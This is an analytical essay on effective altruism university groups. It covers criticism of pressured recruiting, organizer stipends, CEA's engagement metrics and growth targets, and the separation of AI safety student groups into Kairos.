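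In a footnote, CEA acknowledged that organizers had sometimes been "too hyped/ overly zealous" but said, "We are just pretty far from that world right now." CEA staff often talk to organizers and may well have noticed a change. But the early results they published were organizers' ratings of the program, their motivation, and the number of students signing up. After the August retreat, organizers rated their motivation to build groups at 8.4 out of 10, up from 7.2, and Joris P, who ran the team, reported that applications to the pilot groups' fellowships had more than doubled. These results don't establish whether organizers had become less overzealous, since an overzealous organizer could also be highly motivated and attract many applicants.

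In a talk to organizers in early 2023, McCurdy had described an imaginary conversation in which Zealous Zack gives Skeptical Serena a confident answer about long-term effects. When Serena objects again, he is already talking to someone else. Like Hawking, McCurdy thought that organizers rarely hear from the people they put off. CEA is no more likely to hear from them.

The talk warned against two other types of organizer. Overly Open Otis agrees to spend the group's time on whatever problem a member feels strongly about, and Exclusionary Enid assumes that anybody who disagrees with her hasn't understood. When McCurdy published a written version in May 2024, she thought she had probably become too worried about the risks of student organizing and had been wrong to sound less enthusiastic about it over the past year. CEA has since advertised organizing enthusiastically. *One of the Highest-Impact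 Things You Can Do As A Student?* (Benzo and CEA Groups Team, 2025) invited students to run groups, and CEA was making the same case in 2026.

### Should students be paid to organize?

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* also argued that paying student organizers might do harm. The Columbia group's president wanted funders to pay according to need, or at least to pay less. At Open Philanthropy's 2022 starting rates for American undergraduates, someone organizing for ten hours a week would have earned $11,250 to $20,000 a year.

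A commenter under *University EA Groups Need Fixing* worried that paying organizers could bias their beliefs. Organizers who think funders pay more readily for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general will probably talk more about AI safety. Because promoting something for money while doubting it is uncomfortable, they may gradually come to believe it without noticing why. The bias could spread as some organizers later take jobs in EA organizations. The commenter accepted some pay but preferred to err on the side of too little.

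The former organizer who had helped restart a university group was "quite certain" that CEA would have funded them if they had lied and said that they prioritized AI safety. They weren't willing to lie, so their account doesn't show what CEA would have done. Still, if students believe that funders reward one opinion, some will express it whether or not the funders care.

McCurdy defended paying some students because it gives them time. She had held part-time jobs in college, and being paid to run her group let her do what she considered most valuable. She turned the money down in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. Without pay, students with well-off parents can organize more easily than those who have to work. McCurdy was sympathetic to need-based pay, which would address this, but she thought need was hard to track.

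CEA compromised by making its stipends opt-in, so organizers had to ask for the money. It also held back part of each stipend until the end of the semester, when it could check that organizers had met its requirements. Most organizers still received a stipend, at least at first. In the fall of 2023, 36 of the 43 people in UGAP received one. CEA was still considering need-based grants that September but wasn't sure they were practical.

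CEA went further than the Columbia president had asked. By 2026 OSP did not pay organizers, though CEA invited people to contact it if this affected their ability to apply. It is unclear how much the argument over pay influenced that decision. Other funders also changed their policies. In August 2022, a year before the Columbia post, the EA Infrastructure Fund announced that it was ending most of its university group funding, according to *University groups*, an index of forum posts. Open Philanthropy announced changes to its funding in December 2024.

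Ending stipends also weakened oversight, because CEA could no longer withhold part of an organizer's pay until the work was done. It could still review how groups spent their expense grants, but spending records don't show whether organizers answered skeptics' objections.

### What the written advice tells organizers to do

The clearest instructions on persuasion date from July 2022, two months after Hawking's post. McCurdy wrote that organizers should "empower and enable talent, not … evangelize or persuade", and told them, "You are not a teacher. You are a fellow explorer." She advised them to admit when they don't know something. If women, ethnic minorities or poorer students were leaving in disproportionate numbers, she wanted organizers to ask whether something other than EA's ideas was driving them away. McCurdy based the post on a presentation for new UGAP organizers and took much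 of the wording from the Global Challenges Project, so some of this advice may be older than the criticism.

One commenter thought organizers were already too humble. Newcomers who ask about an issue often just want to know what people in EA think, and a vague answer about respecting many values doesn't help them. This view is compatible with Hawking's complaint, because a clear answer gives the newcomer something to argue with.

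McCurdy's advice to favor the most committed members and distribute time "proportionately to impact" fits poorly with the criticism. A conscientious organizer might spend that time with Alice, who reasons carefully, but it is easier to see whether members act on the ideas than whether they reason well about them. The Columbia president could have thought he was following this advice when he invested in his two AI safety students.

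CEA's resource page for organizers says of one-on-ones, "Spend as much time listening as you do speaking." It also advises organizers discussing donations to keep their opinions to themselves unless asked. The page still recommends the older guide by Thomas. If recruiters were pushy despite that guide, repeating its instructions may not achieve much.

The same page suggests taking notes on what to send the person afterwards, but doesn't advise organizers to ask permission first. Hawking had objected to organizers keeping this kind of record without permission. The EA Groups Resource Centre's *Event Advice* lists a separate page on customer relationship management as a resource for organizers, so CEA treats contact databases as a normal part of running a group.

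Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer and data protection officer, gave more specific advice on personal data in a guest post. She told EA and AI safety groups in Britain and the European Union that data protection law applies to them however small they are, and gave them templates for privacy policies. She thought enforcement was unlikely but that having no policy could damage trust. Effective Ventures, the charity that long housed CEA, states in its *Privacy Policy* that EA groups may pass on members' names, email addresses and phone numbers. A student is unlikely to read that before having coffee with an organizer, and would learn more if the organizer asked permission to take notes.

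In 2024, Farestvedt updated CEA's resource page with new guidance for retreat organizers, recommending clear objectives, inexpensive venues and "actionable next steps", such as a session for applying to 80,000 Hours. CEA's later collection, *EA Groups Resource Centre 2025* (2025), has sections on outreach, career guidance and members' wellbeing.

### Research teams or groups of friends

Some people thought better advice wouldn't be enough because groups had the wrong purpose. In March 2024 an anonymous forum member complained that university groups seemed to be selling EA by convincing students to accept its main causes. The member said organizers started with the impact they wanted and worked backwards to the people they needed to produce. The member proposed that groups become "impact-driven truth-seeking teams", whose members would work together on how to do the most good, as a small research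 team would, without pretending to have the answer already.

Such a team could still read EA's research and defer to experts, but members should notice when they are deferring and preferably form their own view first. The author thought many fellowship courses read "more as manifestos than research agendas". Some promising students would probably work on something EA doesn't prioritize, or avoid the EA label altogether, but the author thought the approach was still worth it. Persuading everyone else might make sense if people in EA knew for certain which problems mattered most, but they are guessing, especially undergraduate organizers.

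A commenter defended the EA handbook, which most groups use for their fellowships. Three of its weeks focus on principles, and in the seventh week participants discuss forming independent opinions and where EA might be wrong. This gives them room to disagree, but a student who objects in the first session, as Hawking's friend did, could wait six weeks for it. The commenter also warned that too much abstract discussion drives students away or lets them treat EA as an intellectual exercise that never affects their plans. They liked the proposal but thought it still lacked a really convincing example, and hoped groups would experiment.

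Another community builder wanted less emphasis on principles and more on ordinary friendship. After a gathering of British organizers, this author argued that EA groups should learn from successful student societies, including churches and a climbing group for trans people. The author suggested that groups welcome people who want to help others, then play board games, watch films and talk about whatever interests them. One-on-ones felt contractual to the author, as if people only wanted to talk to help someone's career. The author also thought introductory fellowships made friendship awkward by putting one student in charge of the others.

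The author was equally unimpressed by groups that advertise their openness to criticism, because pointing newcomers to a list of objections can be like a pastor listening kindly to a doubter while waiting for him to return to the flock. The author knew many people who weren't convinced by AI safety but felt obliged to work on it, and thought they should be able to reject it and remain welcome. The author compared a good organizer to a dungeon master in Dungeons & Dragons, who prepares a world for the players but doesn't decide where they go.

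CEA was already telling organizers in 2022 to have fun and make real friends, so the disagreement is mostly about what the friendships are for. McCurdy's advice treated them as a way to help people engage with EA and then do useful work, while the dissenting author valued them for their own sake. A member who comes for the board games can lose interest in AI safety and still have a reason to come. But friends can also exert more pressure than a facilitator she meets once a week, particularly if they all agree. The dissenting author and the advocate of truth-seeking teams both relied mainly on intuition, and neither compared groups that had tried the different approaches.

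The table dates the criticism from Hawking's May 2022 post. An outside check means someone other than CEA or the organizers looked at what groups did.

| Complaint | Response | Date | Predates the criticism? | Outside check on practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers try to win arguments in one-on-ones | Oxford guide advises against it; CEA recommends the guide | 2018 | Yes | None known |
| New organizers get little guidance | UGAP mentoring and training, later merged into OSP | Pilot in 2021; merged in 2024 | Yes | None known; mentors rely mainly on organizers' accounts |
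| Recruiters are pushy | CEA tells new organizers not to evangelize | July 2022 | Published after it; some wording may be older | None known |
| Facilitators can't answer objections | CEA tests applicants' grasp of counterarguments | Described in August 2023 | Unclear | None known |
| Pay distorts organizers' judgment | CEA makes stipends opt-in; OSP pays none | Opt-in by August 2023; no stipend in 2026 | No | Anyone can read OSP's terms; no known study of the effect on organizers |
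| Groups steer members towards AI safety | CEA pilots closer support for "principles-first" groups | July 2024 | No | None known |
| Retreats put pressure on newcomers | CEA updates its retreat guidance | 2024 | No | None known; a CEA intern reviewed retreats using interviews and groups' own surveys |
| Organizers keep records without asking | A lawyer offers groups privacy templates | After the criticism | No | None known; the lawyer thought enforcement unlikely |

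## Did the measures of success change?

CEA has changed its measures of success several times since it began paying organizers, but it still counts highly engaged EAs (HEAs). Hawking warned in 2022 that organizers who see their job as producing HEAs would neglect the people who ask hard questions. Rewriting all of CEA's advice might not change organizers' goals if CEA still judged groups by the same numbers.

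### How a count can create pressure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. The number of committed members is a reasonable sign of a good group as long as nobody is trying to raise it, because students tend to stay where the discussions are good. Once organizers try to raise it, they will also find methods unrelated to good discussions.

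Suppose Ines now runs her university's group and has four free hours before a call with her mentor, who will ask how many members have become highly engaged. She could spend an hour each with four students who already agree with her, and perhaps two of them would apply to a conference and change their career plans, adding about two to her count. She could instead spend the time answering a skeptic like Hawking's Alice, who may remain unconvinced and add nothing to the count. Ines can prefer the four students without meaning to put pressure on anyone.

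Counting committed members can also change recruiting even if no organizer changes what they do in response. If a funder supports ten groups and renews the five with the most committed members, the remaining organizers will tend to be those who get commitments quickly, whatever their methods. Some of them will go on to mentor new organizers.

### How CEA judged grants from 2018 to 2021

CEA's Community Building Grants paid people to run local groups in cities, countries and universities. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) reported on the first round, it had made 22 offers worth $623,000, nearly all to fund full-time or part-time organizers. CEA planned to judge a grant's first year mainly by how many members applied for internships or graduate programs in "priority areas" and reached at least the interview stage. In later years, it would count the members who went on to work in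 those areas. To decide which careers counted, CEA started with a list that 80,000 Hours recommended and broadened it somewhat.

CEA warned from the start that the measure could lead organizers to push members towards jobs that didn't suit them, or to believe that career changes mattered most and stop questioning the metric. To prevent this, it offered credit for other achievements case by case and required organizers to be good representatives of EA. However, organizers could count interviews in advance but had to guess what else CEA would value.

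Harri Besceli, who managed these grants from 2018 to 2021, recalls in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) that he and his colleagues decided on further funding mainly by reading case studies of members who had landed potentially impactful jobs. He later decided that this method had been a mistake. Many organizers also gave members career advice, so their income could depend on what those members chose. Besceli says he would be very wary of sending students to a university career counselor who worked on those terms. He finds it hard to tell what effect the incentive had, and he gives no example of an organizer who pushed someone into the wrong career.

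For *CEA's 2020 annual review*, staff applied the method to 2019 by surveying 145 members of groups that had received ten of the larger grants. They judged that 86 members had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA, and rated the group's influence as weak in 64 of those cases, moderate in 19 and strong in 3. One of the strong cases was a technical researcher who made friends at a group retreat, became more involved, and went on to technical workshops and coaching from 80,000 Hours. The Columbia president had followed a similar path before deciding that he had been duped. A survey of current members would be unlikely to reach someone who had left after reaching that conclusion.

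The review also praised a grant to an organizer at Brown University, whose group went from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year. The organizer may have identified all 37 correctly, but CEA was relying on her own count to assess her work.

By the end of 2020, CEA had loosened its definition of success. In *CEA's plans for 2021* (2020), it aimed for members to change careers or pledge a tenth of their income, based on a good understanding of EA principles. It didn't feel well placed to rank careers and planned to be "relatively agnostic" about them. *CEA grew a lot in the past year* similarly defines highly engaged EAs as people who care impartially about others, think very carefully about how to help and take significant action. An organizer who applied this definition strictly would exclude a student who had merely picked up the right opinions, but careful thought is harder to observe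 than a career change.

This more open definition predates Hawking's post by over a year, so it can't have been a response to the post. The case studies also continued. CEA required them from EA Philippines for a grant that ran until January 2022, and the organizers wrote up the 12 people they thought best showed the group's impact. One student had given up plans for finance or general technology work to pursue AI safety, another had turned to alternative proteins, and a third person had become chief operations officer of a climate education charity. The organizers evidently felt free to report a range of careers. Two of the 12 were organizers on the grant, and nobody in the collection had tried EA and disliked it.

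For a time CEA also valued groups mainly for what happened to their organizers. McCurdy later explained that her team had directed its support this way because it had seen evidence that much of a group's impact came from its organizers. She apologized to a former organizer for not making this clear, and said CEA now tries to help groups do well overall.

### CEA's growth model

Engagement with most of CEA's programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, after FTX collapsed. At the start of 2025, CEA made growth a priority for the whole organization and built a model to measure it. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as an engagement funnel with numbered tiers. CEA places people in a tier based on what they did that year.

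- **Tier 2, "Exploring EA".** A person qualifies by viewing at least three pages of EA's main website, clicking a link in the newsletter, logging in to the EA Forum, or attending an online event, a one-day-style EA Summit or a group's introductory event.
- **Tier 3, "Actively Involved with EA".** This takes something more sustained, such as finishing an introductory fellowship, attending an EAGx conference, or reading at least 20 forum posts and writing a post or comment.
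- **Tier 4, "Committing to Impact".** CEA counts people who attend EA Global and the HEAs in the groups it supports.
- **Tier 5, "Actualizing Impact".** A person must have qualified for one of the tiers above in the previous three calendar years and now hold a job that CEA considers high-impact, according to public LinkedIn data.

Anyone who reaches a higher tier also counts in the lower ones. For 2026, CEA is adding a Tier 1 for people who have heard of EA and a Tier 6 for its leaders.

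CEA acknowledges that these are rough proxies. Attending EA Global doesn't commit anyone to anything, but the conference's admissions standard is close to what CEA has in mind for Tier 4. Tier 5 is loose enough to include someone who clicked one newsletter link in 2023 and started a suitable job in 2025, even if the newsletter had nothing to do with the job. CEA says it isn't claiming credit for these careers. About 30 percent of Tier 5's growth came from professionals who already had such jobs and were engaging with CEA for the first time.

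CEA aimed to grow every tier by 7.5 to 10 percent in 2025, a target based mostly on what staff thought they could achieve. It reported growth of 20 to 25 percent. For 2026, it is aiming for 15 percent in the new Tier 1 and about 10 percent in the others. These targets are lower than the growth it reported for 2025 because CEA wants to spend 2026 preparing for faster growth from 2027.

CEA took the targets seriously. In *Growing requires growth*, McCurdy (2026) recalls introducing "must-hit" goals, for which staff should be prepared to "run through walls". Halfway through 2025, staff weren't sure they would meet these goals, and she used a team retreat to refocus everyone. The goals applied to CEA's staff, and student organizers' pay no longer depended on their results, as it had under the old grants. But HEAs in the groups CEA supports count towards the Tier 4 total, so some of the pressure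 could still reach students.

### What the counts show

Several of CEA's printed growth rates don't match the counts beside them, so the table shows growth recalculated as the increase divided by the 2024 figure.

| People counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth from the counts | Growth as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% | 25% |
| Tier 3 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% | 25% |
| Tier 4 | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% | 25% |
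| Tier 5 | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | 20% | 20% |
| HEAs, ordinary supported groups | about 200 | about 275 | 38% | 135% |
| HEAs, pilot university groups | 36 | 84 | 133% | 233% |
| Fellowship graduates, ordinary supported groups | about 650 | about 700 | 8% | 9% |
| Fellowship graduates, pilot university groups | 113 | 235 | 108% | 209% |
| EAGx attendees | 2,866 | 3,238 | 13% | 20% |

For HEAs and for graduates at pilot universities, CEA seems to have printed the 2025 number as a percentage of the 2024 number instead of the percentage increase. Eighty-four is 233 percent of 36, but an increase of 133 percent. This error doesn't explain the EAGx figure. The small differences in the tier totals could come from rounding, so CEA's headline claim of 20 to 25 percent holds up.

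The combined number of HEAs from the two kinds of group rose by roughly half, from about 236 in 2024 to about 359 in 2025. Some of this increase came from CEA supporting more groups and reviving several at pilot universities, including Stanford's. The figures therefore don't show whether a typical group produced more HEAs, or how it did so.

CEA didn't compare attendance at introductory events with the number of people who finished fellowships, though that comparison is more relevant to the complaints. At the pilot universities, 205 people attended introductory events in 2024 and 638 did in 2025. If everyone who finished a fellowship had first attended one of these events, the number who came but didn't finish a fellowship rose from 92 to 403. Graduates fell from 55 to 37 percent of attendees at these universities, and from about 65 to about 47 percent in the other groups. There may be nothing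 wrong with this, since groups that advertise more widely will attract more people who are only curious. But the share could also fall because more people disliked what they found, and CEA would report growth in either case.

### CEA's safeguards

CEA tried to stop staff from chasing numbers. McCurdy wrote that no metric is "non-goodhartable", so she and her colleagues adopted principles to go with the targets. Under one of these, "Greater than Numbers", staff should choose real impact when it conflicts with a target. Li and colleagues give the example of CEA's board of EA opportunities, which CEA held back from advertising because it doubted the service was ready, although more visitors would have raised the Tier 3 count.

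CEA also left the admissions bar for EA Global unchanged. It attracted more people partly by moving its East Coast conference to New York and sending more email. Average satisfaction rose at all three conferences that year. CEA tracks the useful actions attendees report taking, and it invests in the pilot universities even though they add few people to its totals. McCurdy said she was "actively fighting" to rule out lower standards as a way to grow.

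When CEA announced the strategy, McCurdy named risks that its critics would recognize. Growth could make the community reason less well, or draw in people whose involvement turned out badly for them or for the world. She asked organizers not to change their plans in response to the strategy, because groups that try too hard to grow can defeat their own purpose. Her earlier advice on whom to recruit still stood.

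The admissions bar prevents anyone from inflating Tier 4 by admitting every applicant. But a student who could have met the bar and quit her group in October never applies, and conference surveys reach only attendees. CEA also asks mentors to encourage groups to send their committed members to conferences, and some groups hold events where members apply together. That may be good advice for many students, but it also adds people to Tiers 3 and 4, including any who would have been better off staying home to read opposing arguments.

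McCurdy used much of the capacity of CEA's groups team to build the growth model and pursue the targets, and says that support for groups suffered as a result. In the year that CEA began measuring groups' growth more carefully, it had less time to find out how they treated people.

### Does a funnel close the question?

Besceli returned to CEA in 2025 as a manager of its EA Infrastructure Fund and left in March 2026. Two months later he published his case against the growth strategy, along with criticism of how CEA had handled its reputation since FTX.

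People in EA often describe it as a question, "How can I do the most good?", rather than an ideology. Besceli argues that a funnel is hard to reconcile with this. If community builders succeed when people take jobs the builders already think are best, they have answered the question before the newcomer starts to think about it. He thinks measures of engagement distort less than measures of career change but also favor agreement, because it is easier to engage people who already share EA's outlook. Someone may accept EA's principles but reject its emphasis on AI or its habit of quantifying everything. Others then see her as less "aligned", she gets fewer opportunities, and she drifts away. Besceli gives CEA credit for measures such as a contest for the best criticism of EA, but he sees them as patches on a system that still favors agreement.

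He offers little evidence that EA has become more ideological. He cites a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70 percent of respondents called EA an ideology, and his impression that the experienced members he knows have mostly stopped taking part. His account of the grants is stronger because he ran them.

The post drew dozens of comments. Tristan Katz, who knows the groups in Switzerland, replied that EA has always meant answering the question and then acting on the answer. Swiss organizers ask newcomers to compare causes for themselves and offer EA's usual answers as options. Katz compared them to a science teacher who explains how greenhouse gases warm the planet, tells students to question everything, and is pleased when some become climate scientists. Another commenter asked whether EA's answers are as certain as a textbook account of the cell. Katz conceded that they aren't and suggested economics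 or conservation biology as a better comparison. A third commenter thought the arguments about AI and the long-term future are much less certain than economics too, and noted that many economists dispute them.

Much depends on how settled those answers are, because an organizer who teaches a well-established finding is hardly treating an open question as closed. But even in a settled subject, few people would want to pay a teacher according to how many pupils chose the career the teacher preferred.

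McCurdy answered that treating EA as a question matters, "but a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone." She wanted metrics so that CEA could tell whether people were acting, and asked critics for evidence that its programs were harming the community. Arden Koehler, a longtime member of EA, agreed that EA feels less like an open question than it used to. She thought this was partly a legitimate response to AI, since people who expect dangerous systems soon have less time to debate. The philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that restraint also has a downside, because if EA is working well, every capable person it fails to reach is a loss.

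An organizer in Lund, Sweden, said the group there had never fixated on career changes, regardless of what CEA might have funded, and doubted that many other groups had. This is a counterexample to Besceli's worry about incentives, although organizers are probably not the best judges of their own motives.

Other commenters wanted to measure different things. David Manheim thought Besceli had the problem backwards, and that groups are most likely to fool themselves when they count engagement with their own community. He would count effective donations and useful careers, whether or not the people involved were connected to EA. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to judging student groups by job placements because he feared EA might become a recruiting pipeline for the AI company Anthropic. Gemma, a longtime volunteer in London, suggested asking members how confidently they can explain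 their reasoning to friends and family outside EA, and how many people they could comfortably talk to about a career change. She would also check whether inactive members still feel connected.

Besceli suspected that many people support EA's growth mainly because it brings talent into AI safety. If that is the aim, he thought it would be more honest to recruit for AI safety openly.

### Which measures would find the people who left?

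CEA's model can't show how many people CEA lost, because it compares the size of each tier from one year to the next. Tier 4 grew by about 1,000 people in 2025, which could mean that 500 left and 1,500 joined, or that 2,000 left and 3,000 joined. A student who went to EA Global in 2024 and only clicked a newsletter link in 2025 would drop to Tier 2, and a student who cut ties with EA would no longer be counted. McCurdy lists tracking people's paths through CEA's programs as unfinished work. *Building sustainable momentum*, by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, also says that CEA needs better monitoring and evaluation, and CEA hired a director for this in January 2026.

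Existing surveys can't fill the gap. In a comment on Besceli's post, James Herbert of EA Netherlands pointed out that satisfaction in the 2024 EA Survey was stable overall, though lower among people who had joined longer ago. Another commenter replied that the growth strategy was too recent to have affected those answers. People who found their first meeting creepy are also unlikely to fill in a survey of the EA community.

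The simplest improvement would be to track everyone who attends an introductory event, including those who never return. Someone outside the group could contact a random sample six months later and ask whether anyone answered their objections, whether they felt free to disagree, and, if they stopped coming, why. At the pilot universities, roughly 400 people didn't finish a fellowship in 2025. If those who replied were typical, 100 replies would be enough to estimate the share who felt pressured, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

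To test Hawking's theory about Alice and Bob, groups would also need to record what people thought before they joined. Suppose 40 skeptics and 40 sympathizers start a fellowship. If 20 of each finish, the course is losing both kinds of student equally. If 8 skeptics and 32 sympathizers finish, it is losing four-fifths of the skeptics, although the number of graduates is the same. The interviewers would still have to ask the skeptics why they left, since some may have had a fair hearing and remained unconvinced.

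Groups could also check whether their invitations to retreats, conferences and further courses depend on which causes people had said they favored. This would have caught the Columbia president's favoritism towards students who chose AI safety.

Goodhart's law applies to these measures too. If CEA rewarded groups for keeping their skeptics, organizers could turn away the most stubborn ones before the fellowship began, and if it rewarded good exit interviews, organizers could choose who was interviewed. The results would be more trustworthy if outsiders chose the sample and no organizer's funding depended on the answers.

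## Why did AI safety groups separate from effective altruism groups?

Besceli thought that people who support EA for the sake of AI safety should recruit for AI safety openly. Some student groups had been doing roughly that since 2022. In the middle of that year, about 16 university groups worldwide ran substantial AI safety activities, most of them EA clubs. By October 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups. Many had started inside EA groups and become more independent, according to *AI Safety University Organizing* (Covarrubias and Ovic, 2024), which collected the opinions of organizers from 13 of the groups.

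The early organizers set up separate groups mainly because they expected them to recruit more of the students they wanted. William MacAskill gave a different reason in August 2023, when he replied to the Columbia president's complaint about pressure. He thought separation would leave EA freer to consider several answers to the question of how to do the most good.

### Students who ignored EA

Most computer science students don't associate the words "effective altruism" with computers. In 2022, advocates of AI safety groups argued that a reading group on AI would attract students whom a general EA course would miss, partly because many were just curious about deep learning. One guide advised organizers to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of their publicity to seem more mainstream. A student could therefore join a group without the EA label and still not know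 its organizers' main concern.

Organizers at Harvard and MIT tried the idea on a large scale. Over three months in the fall of 2022, a reading group of about 15 students became two organizations. Their introductory fellowship drew more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending late in the term. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) attributes the interest to publicity that emphasized intriguing technical problems over altruism, and to members who recommended the fellowship to friends.

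*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), written by an organizer who helped run the MIT group, directly compares AI safety field building with EA community building ("CB"). AI safety programs at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA programs for similar outreach. The gap was wider among students with relevant backgrounds, such as winners of international science competitions. A commenter at Carnegie Mellon had also seen strong interest in AI safety there, with little overlap between the two audiences. This is good evidence for the 2022 argument, although application numbers can't show how groups treated applicants.

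The MIT organizer thought another advantage of separating was that people more easily accept spending on office rent, organizers' salaries and workshops at large venues when it isn't done in the name of altruism. That may well be true, but a retreat can be just as persuasive under another name.

Separate groups make their purpose clearer, because a student who joins an AI safety group at least knows which problem the organizers have chosen. In *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023), McCurdy thought it generally bad to build an EA group to convince people to take particular careers. The Columbia president had joined a group that offered to help him work out how to do good, and he felt duped when he ended up with the answer its organizers favored.

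### Would both sides lose their critics?

MacAskill wrote that AI safety had become big enough that "it should have its own movement, separate from EA". Global health and animal welfare already had their own movements when EA took them up, but AI safety had grown up largely within EA and the neighboring rationalist community, which is devoted to clear reasoning. MacAskill wanted even more resources for AI safety, but he feared that it would end up "eating EA", which he thought would be a major loss. AI progress might slow, the problem might stop being neglected, or the case for working on it might turn out to be wrong in important ways. People would then still need a community that had kept thinking about everything else.

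This argument is about how separation would help EA, and it gives less reason to expect benefits for students in the new AI safety groups. In the same comment, MacAskill pointed out that a local group can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. The temptation to pursue what is easier to count is presumably stronger in a group that exists to produce AI safety researchers.

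One reply to MacAskill asked whether separation would worsen the lack of intellectual diversity that the Columbia president had complained about. People with different priorities at least still talked to each other at shared conferences and meetups. Suppose Ines discusses her plans with five members chosen at random from a large club. If half the members prioritize a problem other than AI, she has a 97 percent chance of meeting at least one of them. If the AI safety supporters form their own club, where only one member in ten prioritizes something else, the chance falls to 41 percent. A member who prefers to work on malaria may not know the best arguments against AI risk, but she shows Ines that people can disagree and still belong.

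One supporter of separation saw little conflict, expecting many AI safety people to keep attending EA conferences. The former Center for Applied Rationality worker disagreed with MacAskill more fundamentally. They had come to prioritize AI safety through EA's principles, thought it wrong to push out people who had done the same, and wanted EA to invest more in teaching those principles. Someone else wondered whether AI safety needed to be a movement at all. Most global health work isn't one, which may protect it from groupthink.

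The argument continued a month later under *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023). One commenter compared EA to a university, which still matters after its students graduate and work elsewhere. Another thought AI safety would suffer if it lost touch with animal advocates, because almost nobody had asked what advanced AI would mean for other species. A third had met global health supporters at EA conferences who were no longer sure they belonged there. Keeping everyone together therefore doesn't guarantee a mixture of views, because if AI safety dominates, the people most likely to disagree with it may leave anyway.

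It is unclear which fear has come true. One advocate of EA groups reported hearing from other organizers that many groups had closed or shrunk, largely because their leaders had moved to AI safety groups. But this is hearsay, and CEA's own counts of engaged students rose in 2025.

### From CEA to Kairos

CEA helped create the organization that now supports AI safety groups. It first offered the groups' organizers mentors for two semesters through its program for EA groups. It then hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn this support into an independent project.

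Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, proposed a separate public identity, partly to reach organizers outside EA. Covarrubias still planned to bring support for AI safety groups up to "feature parity" with what CEA gave EA groups by adapting CEA's written resources, copying its mentoring procedures and bringing over its mentors. But Covarrubias expected AI safety groups to need more technical training and different ways of communicating.

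When CEA advertised for a second co-founder in April 2024, it described AI safety groups as "not inherently linked to EA" and acknowledged that they had mostly copied EA groups and that not every approach had transferred well. The new organization, Kairos, announced itself that October. It took over the mentoring program from CEA, along with a separate program in which researchers mentor newcomers.

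Open Philanthropy still paid for most of the groups. In July 2025, it closed its university program and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, which combined it with mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. This mainly changed who administered the money, as Kairos expected to keep a similar standard for admission and similar levels of funding. A group receives $500 to start, then further funding under a budget that its organizers draft with a mentor. Many organizers now get a payment card with a spending limit instead of a transfer to their own bank account, which makes expenses easier to track.

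The separation also did not end the groups' ties to EA. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists an $886,285 grant to Kairos that Open Philanthropy recommended. An entry for Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* on EA's main website lists "Direct/increased engagement with EA" as one of the program's routes to impact.

### Why only graduate students receive stipends

Pathfinder offers personal stipends to selected graduate students but not to undergraduates. Kairos didn't explain this when it launched the program, but it was keeping a rule that Open Philanthropy had adopted in January 2025. Rose (2024) gave the reasons in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. Undergraduates who run other kinds of clubs are rarely paid, and Rose thought that students who already have to explain unconventional ideas shouldn't also have to defend their pay. Rose called this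 "spending weirdness points wisely". Rose later made an exception for graduate students because paying them is more common and their time is, on average, worth more.

Rose found the decision to stop the stipends difficult, since Open Philanthropy believed they provided real value. A commenter named Habryka thought stopping them was a mistake, because organizers would now have to tell newcomers that paying organizers made sense by the club's own principles but that the funder had stopped because people found it odd. Habryka expected this to look worse than the stipends had, because people respect consistency. Another commenter wanted an exception for undergraduates with financial need.

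Open Philanthropy was responding to how undergraduate stipends looked. Critics of pay in EA groups had also worried that it would lead organizers to believe whatever their funder seemed to reward, a bias that could affect paid graduate students too. Ending undergraduate stipends may have reduced that bias, but Rose didn't give this as a reason.

### Fifty million dollars

Kairos (2026) reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, and announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Kairos's staff had grown from three in January to 12, and it aimed to reach 18 by the end of the year.

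Earlier in 2026, Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project workshops, which the Columbia president had once urged his two AI safety students to apply to. It expected to hold six between June and November, each for about 30 people. Kairos values the workshops because they seem to be the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to "finally make the pivot into full-time work". It also counted about 80 people who had gone through its programs and then taken full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organizations. In its early grants, CEA had also used career changes as a measure of success, which Besceli came to regret.

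In July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, set out to start new AI safety groups at universities. It reported that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had one, and its priorities included Duke, Howard and Williams. Its leaders believe many capable students would start a group if someone approached them, so they planned to look for these "latent founders", persuade them to start, and do some of the early organizing for them.

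Recruiters who ask a student to found a group may be asking her to persuade others before she has made up her own mind. She might be delighted by the offer, especially if she had never thought of founding a group. But the initiative recognizes that a founder has to speak in public, usually alone, and become "the AI safety person" on campus. It would be embarrassing for her to stop believing the arguments a few months later.

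### New audience, familiar methods

Groups clearly changed their names and attracted different students. There is less evidence about how they treat those students, and it is mixed.

The most systematic evidence is a poll from August 2024, in which about 15 organizers at a workshop in the OASIS series voted on a list of claims. Some evidently split their votes.

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
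| Advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risks | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if that sounds gloomy | 3.5 | 8 |
| Introductory fellowships should be selective, for example accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Groups should be selective about membership, hold exclusive events and remove inactive members | All | None |
| Groups should try to collaborate with a campus AI ethics club | 8 | 0.5 |
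| It is fine to co-host social events or coworking with the EA club | 3.5 | 9 |

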